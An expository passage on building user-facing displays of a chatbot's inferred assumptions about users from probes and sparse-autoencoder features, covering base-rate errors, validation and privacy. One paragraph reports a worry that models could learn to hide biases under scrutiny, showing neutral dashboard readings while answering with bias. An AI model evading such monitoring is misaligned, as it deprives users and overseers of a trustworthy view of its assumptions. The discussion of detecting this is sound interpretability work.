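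A plain name should make clear whose attribute it describes and who is guessing. "Teenager: 67%" could mean that the user is probably a teenager, that the model represents the user as one, or that the conversation mentions teenagers. "The answers assume you are a teenager" is better, if tests have shown that the reading tracks the model's answers. Raw feature names are much less clear. One that Marcílio-Jr and Eler obtained for a feature in a small model begins "imperative UI-action tokens", which may be accurate but would mean nothing to most users.

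Descriptions in words avoid jargon, but this makes their errors more dangerous, because a fluent sentence about the user looks like a finding even when the describing model has made it up. The descriptions also vary between conversations, so no single error rate applies to them. Designers could avoid this by asking a decoder a fixed question and allowing only a few answers. They could then measure its accuracy as they would for a probe, but the decoder would no longer give the open-ended descriptions that made it attractive for discovery.

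A display most needs to be able to show "no clear assumption" at the start of a conversation. According to Weaver, a greeting such as "Hi, how are you?" might be enough to shift TalkTuner's age reading from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult", though it gives almost no evidence of age. The display should show "no clear assumption" until the reading passes a threshold that designers have tested on uninformative messages. An inactive dictionary feature can't be taken to mean "no clear assumption" because of feature absorption.

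For control, the evidence favours directions that researchers have tested by steering. A simpler control may also work, since Chen got the same effects by stating the attribute in the prompt. When a user corrects "female" to "male", the system could add a sentence to the hidden prompt instead of changing the activations. Ignoring an attribute is harder, as the attempt to remove race features from Gemma 2 showed, so designers would have to test how a switch labelled "ignore my race" affects the model's answers before offering it.

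Sensitive guesses can hurt people whether they are right or wrong. A correct reading of "in distress" may embarrass someone whose screen others can see, and a wrong one may upset them. Stored readings are also valuable to third parties. Weaver cites an example from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, in which a car dealer's chatbot works out how much a customer is willing to spend. A display might therefore hide sensitive readings until the user asks for them and delete them after the conversation. Leaving them out spares the user from seeing the guess, but the model may still use it.

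### Why most warnings about a rare attribute are wrong

An error rate that sounds good can still produce mostly false readings when the attribute is rare. Take an assumption that the model makes about 2% of users, and a readout with a *sensitivity* of 90% and a *specificity* of 95%. This means that it flags 90% of the users to whom the assumption applies and correctly stays silent for 95% of the others. Among 10,000 users, it would give these results:

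| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes the assumption | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Model doesn't make it | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. In general, with a share $\pi$ of users, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

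The same readout would be right about 95% of the conversations it flags in a test set where the assumption applies to half of them. Researchers usually build test sets with roughly equal classes, so a designer who displays the accuracy measured on such a set will badly mislead users about rare attributes.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct, but the readout misses more cases. If a higher threshold lowered the sensitivity to 60% and raised the specificity to 99.5%, the readout would give 120 correct flags and 49 false ones, so 71% of the flags would be correct. It would miss 80 of the 200 cases instead of 20. For 90% of the flags to be correct at the original sensitivity, the readout could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 other users, or about 0.2%. Showing that the rate is this low takes a large test. Even with no false flags in 1,500 conversations, the true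 rate could still be as high as 0.2% by the usual 95% standard.

The problem is worse for features found by searching a dictionary, because many of the interesting ones are rare. Suppose the model assumes, for one user in 1,000, that the user is planning to harm someone. A readout with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity then gives nine correct flags per 10,000 users and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. The standard detection test for a feature's name doesn't reveal this, because half of its text snippets activate the feature. The test also measures whether the name fits the texts, but people reading the display need to know how often the model makes the named assumption about the user when the feature is active.

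Such a feature could still help researchers who read through the flagged conversations, since they may accept 500 false leads to find nine real ones. A lay user sees only their own flag and would have to be told that it is almost certainly wrong, so it is better not to show them the flag.

### From a discovered feature to a displayed probe

The two methods can share the work. Researchers would use a dictionary to find an assumption worth displaying and a probe to display it. With "the user will act on the answer without checking it" as the candidate, the procedure might go like this:

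1. Researchers compare conversations in which the model gave cautious and incautious answers to similar questions, and look for features that differ on the users' messages. Descriptions in words can suggest further candidates.
2. They check the candidate's name on texts from its whole range of activity, on counterexamples written to break it, and on messages where someone other than the user has the attribute. They also look for the feature in other dictionaries, since many features do not reappear.
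3. They steer and delete the direction to see whether the model's caution changes, then confirm without steering that the reading predicts its ordinary answers.
4. They label a test set of real conversations by what the model's answers reveal about its assumption, and keep the attribute at its natural frequency.
5. They train a probe on separate labelled conversations, choose a threshold that leaves room for "unknown", measure the errors for different groups of users, and test the finished display on lay people.

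The feature's name is used only to guide the search. The probe may not use the feature's direction, because training on labels could find a better one. If an SAE probe is more reliable on the test set, designers can display its reading instead. Either way, the user needs somebody to have measured the errors of the particular reading on display.

Labelling the test set takes the most work. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points requires about 140 conversations in which the model makes the assumption. If these are 2% of all conversations, researchers have to label about 7,000 to find them. Labelling only conversations in which the discovered feature is active would take less work, but it would make the sensitivity look too high because the sample would leave out the cases the feature misses. Researchers can label a larger share of the active conversations, but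 they also need a random sample of the inactive ones and must weight the two groups by their true frequencies.

The error rate applies only to the model version and kind of user tested. Designers would have to repeat the test after each update, and test the homework helper separately from the medical assistant. Weaver reports that participants at a Berkman Klein workshop where Viégas and Wattenberg presented TalkTuner worried that models could start to hide their biases under scrutiny. A developer who trained a model to keep its dashboard readings neutral might cause this by accident. The tests on unsteered answers would then matter most, because biased answers with neutral readings would show that the probe had stopped working.

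### What the display would hide

A panel with four well-tested readings may lead users to think these are the model's only assumptions. Someone who sees correct values for age, gender, education and income might conclude that the model has understood them, while an undisplayed assumption about their mental state shapes every answer. The workshop participants similarly complained that interfaces often simplify a complex system in ways that obscure it. On this view, a strict rule about what may appear on the display protects users from false readings but also hides real ones from them.

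The best reply is to build a second view for experts that keeps unvalidated features visible, along with the evidence for and against them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a roughly similar interface for software that distinguishes human from machine text. Each feature has a card showing its generated description, a score for that description, its contribution to the verdict and the number of times it appeared in human and AI training texts. The interface also highlights the tokens on which the feature is active. A similar view for a chatbot could add the results of steering tests and show which features reappeared in other dictionaries. Participants in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also wanted to examine groups of related features and to search for features by the tokens that activate them, which would help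 when a dictionary has split an attribute into several parts.

An expert view doesn't fully answer the objection, because the user still can't see the hidden assumption. The lay display should therefore state that the model may be making assumptions it doesn't show, and it could have a button for reporting an answer that seems meant for someone else. The man who was offered dresses could have used this button even if the dashboard had not shown gender. With the user's consent, reported conversations would go to the researchers with the expert view, who could search them for features they hadn't considered.

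Building a readout also requires access to the model's activations. TalkTuner and both charts of the model's traits ran on open models, but outside researchers can't build an expert view for a closed commercial chatbot unless the company gives them that access. The workshop's proposals included giving users access to the traits that a model infers about them and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models. If companies showed users these traits without opening their models, users would have to trust the companies' own error rates.
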